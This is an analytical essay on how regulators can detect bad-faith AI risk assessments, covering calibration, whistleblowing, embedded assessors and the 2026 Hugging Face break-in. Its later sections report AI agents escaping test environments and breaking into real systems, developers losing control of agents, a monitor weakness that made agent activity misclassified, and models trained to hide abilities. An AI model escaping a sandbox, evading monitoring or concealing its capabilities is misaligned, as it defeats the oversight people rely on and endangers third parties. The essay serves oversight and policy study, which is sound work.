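The same arithmetic is less useful for AI, where there are far fewer companies. If nine developers each had a 10% chance of having a high-risk model, there would be a 39% chance that none of them had one, so nine low ratings would not be suspicious in themselves. Comparing ratings for similar models would be more informative. If two models do equally well on public biology tests, and one developer says its model has crossed a threshold while the other calls its risk low, at least one of them needs to explain its rating. The regulator would first have to put the ratings on a common scale, because OpenAI's "High" describes what a model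 can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards.

### How Ofcom responded

Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their records and five to reconsider their risk levels. Katten adds that Ofcom took enforcement action against two. The Molly Rose Foundation considered this far too little. It pointed out that one major platform had rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed, and that only one of 69 illegal content assessments rated the risk of suicide offences (encouraging or helping someone to kill themselves) as high. The charity's counts of the records differ slightly from Ofcom's. It argued that Ofcom had "tacitly endorsed" the other ratings by challenging so few.

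"Endorsed" is a slight overstatement, since Ofcom also promised individual feedback to the companies it supervises and warned that it would take action if they did not improve. But the charity is right about the incentive, because a company whose low rating of itself goes unchallenged learns that the rating is safe to submit and will probably submit it again.

Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that all 11 companies it challenged sent revised documents or further information. One was Snap, which had also revised its data protection assessment under pressure from the ICO. Ofcom gave Snap a final chance to fix its illegal content assessment for Snapchat before a formal investigation. Snap submitted a new version on December 1, 2025, and Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025) records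 "significant and meaningful change" in how the company assessed its risks. Ofcom took no further action, but Snap must now adopt a broad range of safety measures to match the risks it has acknowledged. In September 2026 Ofcom announced a similar outcome for Transfer.it, a file-sharing service. The service's owner reassessed the risk of child abuse images and began checking files against known images, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running list of developments by the law firm Reed Smith.

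There is little sign so far that children are seeing less harmful content. Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026), the charity's second survey, found that 34% of teenagers had seen high-risk content in the previous week, compared with 37% a year earlier. Ofcom's research, published in October 2026, found no significant change in the nine months after the children's safety duties began.

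Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped to start the legislation, offered a more charitable reading in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a House of Lords transcript. He said that online harms keep multiplying, so a flat figure may mean that companies are keeping pace with a growing problem. That may excuse the companies' safeguards, but if harms are multiplying, a low rating is harder to defend. Wright also said that the act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take.

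The second year's assessments will be a better test of good faith than the first year's, because the companies now know what Ofcom objected to. In April 2026 Ofcom told 30 providers to submit more than 70 records, covering 43 services, by July 31. Reed Smith's list contains no review of these records up to October 29. Ofcom could compare each company's old and new ratings and ask what evidence supports any that have stayed low.

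Meanwhile, Ofcom has opened formal investigations into some of the largest companies. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began in January and concerns, among other things, whether X's assessments were suitable and sufficient. In October it began investigating whether Meta properly assessed Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing disappearing photographs, before launching it in May, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026).

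### Copied text

A regulator with many assessments can also search them for copied passages. In the 2000s, an environmental assessment for a proposed bauxite mine in Ratnagiri, on India's tropical west coast, described the local birds as living mainly in spruce and birch forests. The author had copied the description from an assessment of a bauxite mine in Russia, and anyone who knew the area could tell that it wasn't based on observing the local birds.

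Copying is often harmless. If Tarn uses the same biology test for each new model, it should describe the test in the same words so readers can see that the test hasn't changed. Companies also have to repeat legal definitions. Copied text is a bad sign in a passage that should be specific to the product, such as the list of features, the reasons for leaving out a threat or the discussion of results.

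Ordinary software can find these passages by comparing an assessment with the company's previous one and with those of its competitors. The regulator can then remove the standard wording and read what is left. The best evidence is a leftover detail that is false for the new product. For example, Tarn's assessment might say that "the model accepts only text", which was true of last year's model but not of the new one, which also accepts photographs. This shows that nobody checked the sentence, though it doesn't prove that Tarn skipped the tests, and the regulator should look at the test records behind that section first.

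Language models make copying harder to detect, because a company can now reword every assessment without doing any new analysis. The Molly Rose Foundation reports that Ofcom was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments as long as they met the legal standard, although the charity and 23 others had warned that platforms could exploit this. Ofcom's position is defensible, since a careful team might use AI to turn its own findings into clear prose. But a search for matching words will miss an empty assessment that AI has rewritten.

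A regulator can replace the company's name in a passage with a rival's and check whether the passage becomes false. "We take biological risks seriously and apply robust safeguards" could apply equally to any developer. Only someone who had tested the model, or invented the result, could write "The model solved 11 of the 14 problems that involved a photograph of a failed culture."

### Audits of environmental forecasts

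The second check is to see later whether an assessment's predictions came true. Researchers have done this with environmental impact statements, which contain many forecasts about matters such as noise, jobs, water quality and fish.

*Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), a large American audit by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what happened after construction. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third clearly matched the actual effect. Many of the rest were too imprecise to score simply as right or wrong. If an agency predicts that a dam will have "some effect on fish", almost any later count of fish will be consistent with the forecast.

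An earlier British audit, which Ronald Bisset described in 1984, covered 791 predictions about four big projects. The auditors could check only 77 of them, because of vague wording, changes to the projects and a lack of monitoring. They judged 57 of the 77 to be probably accurate. A company could report this as a 74% success rate, although those 57 were only 7% of all the predictions.

Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian projects focused on numerical predictions. He expressed accuracy as the ratio between the predicted and actual effects, so 50% means that one was twice the other. Accuracy averaged 44% overall, 53% when the effect was as predicted or milder, and 33% when it was worse. An accuracy of 33% in the worse cases means the effect was roughly three times as large as predicted.

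Those three averages imply that the effect was worse than the Australian forecasters predicted in about 45% of cases. Their errors were larger on average in those cases than in the others. An auditor who counted only how often they were too optimistic would have missed this difference.

An AI regulator can use the British result as soon as an assessment arrives, by counting how many of its predictions anyone could ever check. For example, a regulator could check "We expect no outside tester to get more than 60 on these questions within six months", but "We judge the risk to be low" is too vague to check. Nobody can ever show that a developer was wrong if it makes only vague predictions, so a regulator could reasonably ask it to replace some of them with predictions that have a number and a date.

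### Calibration

A regulator can judge a developer's forecasts fairly only by looking at many of them together. If Tarn gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, Tarn may still have been right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities.

Suppose over two years Tarn makes 70 forecasts of bad news, such as "someone will publish a way around our biology filters within a month of launch". The regulator groups them by the probability Tarn gave each one.

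| Tarn's stated chance | Forecasts | Events to expect | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 70 | 11 | 22 |

Twenty-two bad outcomes occurred, twice as many as Tarn forecast. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the events independent, the chance of 22 or more would have been less than one in a thousand. But the events may not be independent. A single method of getting around filters could make several forecasts wrong at once, so the regulator should check whether many of the 22 had the same cause.

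The direction of the errors is usually better evidence of whether a developer acted in good faith than their size. For example, Tarn and a rival might each predict the scores that independent testers will get for six successive models.

| Developer | Testers' score minus predicted score | Average size of error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | +5, +6, +4, +7, +5, +6 | 5.5 | +5.5 |
| The rival | +12, -10, +9, -13, +11, -9 | 10.7 | 0 |

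Tarn's predictions are nearly twice as close to the actual scores, but they are more misleading near a threshold. If both developers predict a score of 66 when the threshold is 70, the best guess for Tarn's model is about 71.5, which would require more safeguards. The best guess for the rival's model is still 66. The rival's large errors mean it should do more testing or allow a wider margin, but they don't consistently favour a launch.

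Faults such as unnoticed refusals could make even an honest team's errors lean this way at first, so whether Tarn corrects them matters more. After six such results, it could add five or six points to its next prediction. If its staff know about the pattern and still publish another unadjusted figure, it is hard to believe they are taking reasonable care.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models that developers were testing broke into real companies' systems. It would be useful to know how likely the developers had thought this was, but their earlier assessments contain little that a regulator could score.

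The clearest gap is at OpenAI, where the closest thing to a forecast is the decision not to monitor the model that later broke into Hugging Face. That decision suggests the company thought serious trouble was unlikely, but it came with no probability, so nobody can tell whether staff put the chance of a break-in at one in ten or one in a million, or never considered it.

Anthropic had published something closer to a forecast in its February 2026 report, which rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". By August the company had found 141,006 test runs in which its models had unintended internet access, with three incidents in which they broke into real systems. These incidents did not disprove the February rating, because it covered only catastrophic outcomes from one model, and the break-ins were not catastrophes. But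 they were evidence against assuming that Anthropic's test environments were sealed, and the company raised its rating for misalignment.

The figures also show why a forecast needs a unit. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so a forecast of "fewer than one break-in per 10,000 runs" would have been correct, but a forecast of "no break-ins this year" would have been wrong. A developer could call the risk per run very low even though three companies were affected.

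METR's outside assessment of four companies did somewhat better, because METR expected AI agents to become substantially more able to start operations without human permission within months. METR at least got the direction right, though a break-in during a test is not quite the same as starting such an operation, and "substantially" is hard to score.

Incidents are a biased sample, so they can't establish on their own that developers' assessments lean towards reassurance. A break-in can reveal that a developer was too optimistic, but people rarely write about a developer that was too pessimistic when nothing goes wrong. Suppose Tarn gave a 5% chance to each of 20 different accidents, and one happened. Tarn would have been perfectly calibrated, yet a journalist could truthfully report that it had dismissed the accident as unlikely. The regulator therefore needs all of Tarn's forecasts, including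 those about accidents that never happened.

Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation either. Britain's AISI, which has no model to sell, seems to have similarly misjudged how agents would behave in its own hacking tests, which makes honest error by the companies more plausible.

When a developer raises a rating, the regulator should ask whether the old rating was wrong or the facts have changed. Anthropic was correcting an earlier mistake when it revised its February rating because of the contractors' missing biological filters. Its November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research mainly concerned the future, and an honest developer's estimates may well rise as its models improve. Only the first kind of revision counts as an error. If a developer keeps making such corrections, all towards higher risk, it has the same problem as Tarn with its six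 scores.

### Learning before a catastrophe

Developers' most important forecasts are the hardest to check because they are about events that almost never happen. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is, so ten such years would be only weak evidence for the first estimate over the second.

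Near misses, meaning events that could have led to serious harm but did not, provide much more evidence. If there are about 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the first expert's estimate implies one near miss every ten years on average, and the second's implies one a year. Five years without a near miss would strongly favour the first expert, because that would happen about 61% of the time if she was right and only 0.7% of the time if the second expert was right. The 2026 break-ins are near misses, and running lists such as OpenAI's published cases make it possible to count near misses.

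The assumed ratio is the weak point, because nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each catastrophe. Some catastrophes might also come without any such warning. For example, a model that can hide its behaviour could produce fewer visible near misses as it became more dangerous. The number of near misses counted also depends on how hard the developer looks for them.

Predictions about intermediate steps avoid some of these problems because they can be checked within months. Before launching its next model, Tarn could predict the model's score on a new set of biology questions, how many conversations its filters will flag in the first month, and how long outsiders will need to find a way around them. Tarn's argument that the risk of catastrophe is low depends on all of these predictions. If Tarn expects its filters to hold for six months and someone defeats them in two days, the regulator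 learns that part of the argument was wrong before anyone has made a weapon.

Developers might respond by shading their forecasts, but a suitable scoring rule can discourage this. One standard method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it. Lower scores are better. If Tarn's staff really believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening, their expected score for saying so is

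0.2 × (1 - 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 - 0.2)² = 0.16

Suppose a developer believes an outcome has a 20% chance, and the regulator grades its forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The developer's expected score is 0.16 if it says 20%, about 0.18 if it says 5% to sound reassuring, and 0.25 if it says 50% to be safe. Stating its real belief gives the best expected score, but a small misstatement worsens the score only slightly, and a developer may value a reassuring headline more than a good score. It could also improve its average with easy predictions, such as a 99% chance that its model will fail a test far beyond its abilities. The regulator should therefore choose some of the questions itself, particularly about test results close to a threshold, and collect the answers before anyone runs the tests.

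## How a regulator gets from warning signs to a finding

A missing threat model is a warning sign, and so is a series of forecasts that were all too reassuring. But honest developers sometimes show the same signs, so a regulator that treated one sign as proof of bad faith would punish many of them.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 risk assessments, of which 10 were done in bad faith. The regulator uses a check that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The check flags eight of the 10 bad-faith assessments and nine of the 90 good-faith ones, so only eight of the 17 flags, or 47%, are correct.

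The regulator then runs a second, independent check of the same quality on those 17. On average it flags 6.4 of the eight bad assessments and 0.9 of the nine good ones, so the share in bad faith rises to

6.4 / (6.4 + 0.9) ≈ 88%

Each check flags bad-faith assessments eight times as often as good-faith ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of bad faith by eight. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 8 to 9 after one flag, and reach 64 to 9 after two. A regulator that waits for both flags can be more certain, but it misses 3.6 of the 10 bad-faith assessments, compared with 2 if it relies on one check.

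The result also depends on how common bad faith is. If only two of the 100 assessments were in bad faith, an assessment with one flag would have a 14% chance of being one of them, and an assessment with two flags would have a 57% chance. Nobody knows the true share among AI developers, or the error rates of any of these checks, so a regulator can't calculate the actual probability this way. It can still conclude that one flag is enough to justify asking the developer a question, but not enough to justify a penalty.

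### Why warning signs cluster

The 88% figure is too high for most real cases because the signs are rarely independent. A careful team at a small company may cover few threat models, make few attempts per question and keep untidy logs, all because it has only four people. A regulator that counted these as three separate signs would overstate the evidence against the team, since all three result from its size.

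Suppose a first check flags 9 honest assessments and 8 made in bad faith. If a second check flags 60% of those honest assessments and 90% of those made in bad faith, it will flag, on average, 5.4 honest ones and 7.2 made in bad faith. The share made in bad faith therefore rises only from 47% after the first check to 57% after the second.

A regulator should look for warning signs that are unlikely to share an innocent cause. A short deadline may explain both narrow coverage of risks and limited testing, but it is much harder to find one innocent explanation for narrow coverage and an employee's report that her manager removed a test.

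### An order of inquiry

The regulator should start with steps that burden the company little and need little justification, and require stronger grounds for each later step, because a company can lose customers over an undeserved penalty but only an afternoon to an unnecessary question. The table uses the version of Tarn's assessment in which staff deliberately left out photographs.

| Step | What the regulator does | What it finds at Tarn |
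|---|---|---|
| Read for signs | Compares the assessment with the sales page | The product reads photographs, but the tests used only text |
| Put written questions | Asks whether staff know of any feature that raises the biology score by more than five points | Tarn answers that they know of none |
| Demand drafts and logs | Asks for every run, each draft of the test plan and the messages about its scope | The first plan included photographs, and a manager deleted them |
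| Interview | Speaks to the people who ran the tests, one at a time | A biologist says she objected to the deletion |
| Rerun | Repeats the tests that decided the conclusion and a random sample of the rest | The score is 52 with text and 81 with photographs |
| Decide | Chooses between feedback, correction and a penalty | Tarn gave a false answer, so a penalty is appropriate |

The regulator sends written questions before it demands documents so that Tarn has to commit to an answer without knowing what the regulator will find. An honest company can also end the matter at this stage, for example by sending a memo written before the tests that explains why photographs make no difference. The regulator should tell the company to preserve its records in the same letter as the first question, or staff may delete them before the demand for documents arrives.

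The interviews work better after the regulator has read the documents, because a specific question such as "Why did this line disappear on Tuesday?" is harder to evade than a general one such as "Was the testing thorough?" It makes sense to interview the testers first, since executives may know only what the testers told them. The reruns come late because they cost the most, and by then the regulator knows which results to choose and which features to switch on. But if the model is already on sale and the danger seems serious, the regulator should rerun the most important test at once.

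Feedback is enough for an honest error, such as missing a technique that nobody at Tarn knew about. A careless assessment needs a correction by a fixed date, and a penalty if the carelessness was serious or the company repeats it. Intent to mislead deserves a penalty even if the company has since corrected the document. Ofcom has mostly begun with feedback, which suits a first round of assessments better than later ones.

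To win a penalty in a civil case, a regulator generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A single flag at 47% would fall short of that standard. Two flags at 88% are above the threshold, but that figure describes flagged companies in general, and a judge would want evidence about Tarn itself, which the documents and interviews provide.

### Telling carelessness from intent

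Careless staff and dishonest staff can produce the same assessment, so an investigator has to find out what the staff knew when they wrote it. For each piece of evidence, the investigator can ask how likely it would be to exist if the staff had only been careless. If nobody at Tarn had opened the transcripts, nobody would have written a message about what was in them. A message that reads "leave out the photos, they put us over 70" would therefore be close to conclusive evidence of dishonesty.

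People who intend to mislead often avoid writing such messages. Discarded results may be better evidence, because software records them automatically. Staff can have good reasons to throw out runs, such as broken tools, so the investigator should compare the discarded scores with the kept ones. If Tarn ran a test 15 times and discarded five runs for reasons unrelated to their scores, the chance that those were the five highest would be 1 in 3,003. Broken tools usually lower a score, so an innocent explanation would be even less likely.

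When a warning was ignored, the investigator has to trace who received it, whether they understood it and what they did next. An unread email in a crowded inbox suggests carelessness, but if the recipient replied "let's not put this in writing", that suggests they understood the warning and wanted to hide it. Some managers avoid learning the facts, for example by telling staff not to open transcripts because the company would then have to report what was in them. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance of this kind as knowledge.

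Employees can tell an investigator which of a developer's many files to open. But an employee may hold a grudge or have seen only part of what happened, so the regulator should treat a staff report as a lead until documents or other witnesses support it.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

California's SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also tell staff about these rights, run an anonymous reporting channel and keep whistleblowers informed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that whistleblowers can sue an employer that violates these rights and recover legal fees. The Legislature also exempted whistleblowers'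 reports from public records requests, which makes it harder for an employer to find out who sent one.

The main gap is that the act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

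At Tarn, the people most likely to know about the photographs are the engineers who help customers use the product, and assessing catastrophic risk isn't their job. California's general whistleblower law gives such employees some protection if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have even less protection. SB 53 covers employees, so it would have protected few if any of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's contractor platforms if they had reported that the biological filters were off. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

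The size of the protected group matters because most people who see a problem stay quiet. If 10 people at Tarn know about the photographs and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If only two of them feel safe enough to consider reporting, the chance falls to 10%.

From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of whistleblowers' reports, with names left out, according to ZwillGen. A year with no reports could mean either that companies behaved well or that employees were afraid to report.

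### Writing to the checklist

Once developers know which signs a regulator looks for, they will write assessments that avoid them. Suppose 10 of 100 assessments are in bad faith, and a check flags eight of those 10 but also wrongly flags nine of the other 90. Of the 83 assessments without a flag, two are in bad faith, or about 2%. If developers learn to avoid the signs and the check catches only three of the 10, with the same nine wrongly flagged, then seven of the 88 assessments without a flag are in bad faith, or about 8%. That is only slightly lower than the 10% the regulator would have assumed without any check.

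A sign is hard to game if it is much harder for a dishonest developer to produce than for an honest one. The table ranks some reassuring signs from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Reassuring sign | How a developer could fake it | What faking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A named person in charge and a list of limitations | Write two paragraphs | An hour |
| A test for every threat model | Run a cursory test of each | A few days |
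| A written dissent with a reply | Ask a friendly colleague to write a weak one | A few days |
| Complete logs that match the scores | Invent the logs, or test a weaker model | Weeks of work, and several people who must keep quiet |
| A similar score when outsiders choose the questions | Train the model to hide its ability | A difficult research project that may fail |
| A launch delayed after a bad result | Delay a launch that was ready | As much as a real delay |

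Regulators should therefore give little credit for the signs in the first rows and a lot for those in the last ones. The signs that take little effort to produce are still worth checking, because a developer's failure to spend an hour on them is evidence that it wasn't diligent.

Developers who work to a checklist can still do useful tests. If the regulator announces that it expects ten attempts per question with every tool switched on, a developer that only wants to look good still has to run those attempts. The regulator can publish its expectations but keep secret which results it will inspect and when.

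Unannounced sampling relies on secrecy. An official might ask for the logs of three tests that finished the previous week, before anyone has had time to tidy them. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced visits, at the evaluator's discretion, among the options for assessors who work inside a company. Arriving without notice lets an assessor see whether the company's monitoring is running that day, since a company warned weeks ahead could switch it on for the visit.

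The regulator can also plant test cases to which it already knows the answer. For example, it might add 20 invented conversations about biological weapons to the traffic that Tarn's staff review. If they catch 12, their detection rate is about 60%, and if they also flagged 30 real conversations, the traffic probably contained about 50 real ones. With so few planted cases, the true detection rate could be between 36% and 81%, so the number of real conversations could be between about 37 and 83. The estimate also assumes that the planted conversations are as hard to spot as real ones, and if they are easier, the test will overstate Tarn's detection rate.

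Planted cases can also show whether a developer's testers are competent. The regulator could take an existing model, train it to solve a harmless but unusual problem when given the right tools, and ask Tarn's team to find out what it can do. If the team runs one test without tools and finds nothing, its report that another model lacks a dangerous ability deserves little trust. A team would struggle to game this check without getting better at testing.

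### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute from early 2026 shows how hard it can be to reach a finding even when both sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, that February, soon after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said that this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, but that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

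The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the launch broke OpenAI's own safety framework, and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop a model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

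OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. According to that clarification, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

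Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped tests of autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

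That last argument is the strongest, because a company that explains its rule in the document announcing a launch has an obvious motive to explain it in a way that permits the launch. An investigator would look for evidence that OpenAI had read its rule this way before anyone knew how the model would score. An old memo applying the "in conjunction with" reading to another model would help the company a lot. If the phrase first appeared in a draft a few days before launch, after someone had noticed that the safeguards weren't ready, it would look like an excuse.

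OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cyber risk differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It couldn't prove that the model had reached the cyber threshold, but assumed as a precaution that it had. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but there it accepted reassuring results from proxies. This may be reasonable if those results were well below the level of concern, and a regulator could ask to see how close they came.

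The good-faith exemption doesn't cover breaches of a framework, so if the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI broke the law even if its staff sincerely believed they weren't. Their sincerity could still affect the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law).

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The allegation remains unproven. The state sued OpenAI nine months later, but over a different event.

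### From a break-in to a lawsuit

That event was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company disclosed it voluntarily. Politico reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state for a stronger law.

State officials nevertheless followed something like the order of inquiry above. On August 4, in a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. California opened a formal investigation, and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ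 subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Bonta sued on November 16, seven weeks after the subpoena. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53.

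The accusation has become more serious since August. The earlier letter described a careless failure to check. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring.

He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. Ignoring the signs would be intentional, whereas missing them would be careless. OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If true, this weakens any claim that staff knowingly let the attack continue, but not the claim that they knew the environment was weak when they began the test. Messages and alerts from the weeks before the attack would help a regulator determine whether staff ignored the signs or missed them.

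Bonta apparently doesn't have most of them. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He brought the case "on information and belief", before getting the internal evidence he had asked for. A court can order OpenAI to produce more, though this may take a long time. Companies often contest subpoenas for ordinary legal reasons, so the poor response doesn't prove guilt.

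According to Bonta, OpenAI did admit to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its public list contained 19 cases of misbehaviour in mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may be trivial, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI hid the worst cases. The obvious next step is to ask OpenAI why it left each of the others off the list.

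OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps are relevant to the company's conduct after July, but they are weak evidence of what its staff knew before then.

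### Who could do the work

California's SB 53 gives the state little capacity to check assessments before something goes wrong. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits this description, except that the company itself made the first disclosure.

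*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends the law's basic design. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report accepts that for this to work, California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and the government needs better information about serious incidents.

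Four kinds of organisation could do the checking.

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State offices | Can sue, and can compel evidence | Few technical staff, and little routine access |
| The EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models before anything goes wrong | Has to cover every major developer with powers it has barely used |
| Accredited auditors | Examine every developer on a regular schedule | The developer pays, and few auditors have the skills |
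| Embedded assessors | See live systems and talk to staff | The developer can still refuse or end access |

The EU AI Office seems best placed to follow the order of inquiry, because the European Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a written question. Illinois's annual audits will check developers even when nobody suspects a problem, which the other states don't do. The value of these audits will depend on how good the auditors are. A state could test auditors on cases with planted faults and license only those who find the faults.

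Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site. In the first trial at an AI company, in March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the company much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this weakness would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, and no reader of a risk report could have found it.

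The second trial, the six-day investigation at OpenAI, was less satisfactory. There was so much material that METR and Redwood Research had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to a continuing arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessors would control the text, and the company could redact only sensitive information. The report would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A company that refused a request for information would have to tell the assessors why. The assessors would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board, and then to a government body if the company did not address them.

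This last step makes embedded assessors most useful to a regulator. They can't punish a company, but they can find problems for a state attorney general who has that power and may not know where to look. An agreement could let assessors report unresolved concerns to the state without first asking the company. Voluntary arrangements may not allow this. Charnock and colleagues note that a contract could even let a developer withdraw before publication.

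Whoever examines the risk reports won't be able to investigate all of them fully. Suppose nine developers each publish two to four reports a year, and a full inquiry takes one expert a full year. A regulator with ten experts could fully investigate between about a quarter and a half of the 18 to 36 reports. It would do better to read every report, ask questions about most of them, and fully investigate only three or four, including one chosen at random so that no developer can be sure of avoiding a full inquiry.

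### The case against heavy scrutiny

Answering a regulator's questions takes a developer's safety staff away from testing models. The loss may be worse for outside evaluators, because few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect that they may have to take staff off research and tests of unreleased models. A regulator could therefore make models less safe by demanding too many inspections. But missing a problem can also do serious damage. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an inspection that prevented one such incident could justify many others.

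Inspectors may also leak secrets, deliberately or not. They can overhear conversations, and they learn how engineers approach problems, which they can't forget even if they sign a confidentiality agreement. A leak about a dangerous model could help criminals as well as competitors. But sending files and passwords to an outside evaluator is risky too, and inspecting sensitive systems in a locked room on the company's premises may be safer than giving someone remote access.

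Capture is harder to prevent. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to offend it, and most people with the right skills will consider such a job at some point. The Carnegie report lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, another who has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that any of them slanted the report, and the state office gained an expert, but they do show how small the field is. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI regulators could adopt a similar rule, although a longer wait would discourage good candidates.

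The objection most relevant to good faith is that if investigators can use any written doubt against a company, its lawyers will advise staff to stop writing doubts down. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If developers responded by writing less, investigators would lose the messages they use to tell carelessness from intent.

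A regulator can reduce this problem by making clear that it will penalise a company for ignoring a doubt, but never for recording one. If Tarn's biologist writes that the threshold is too high, and her manager replies the next day with reasons and a plan for another test, the regulator should count the exchange in Tarn's favour, even if the biologist turns out to be right.
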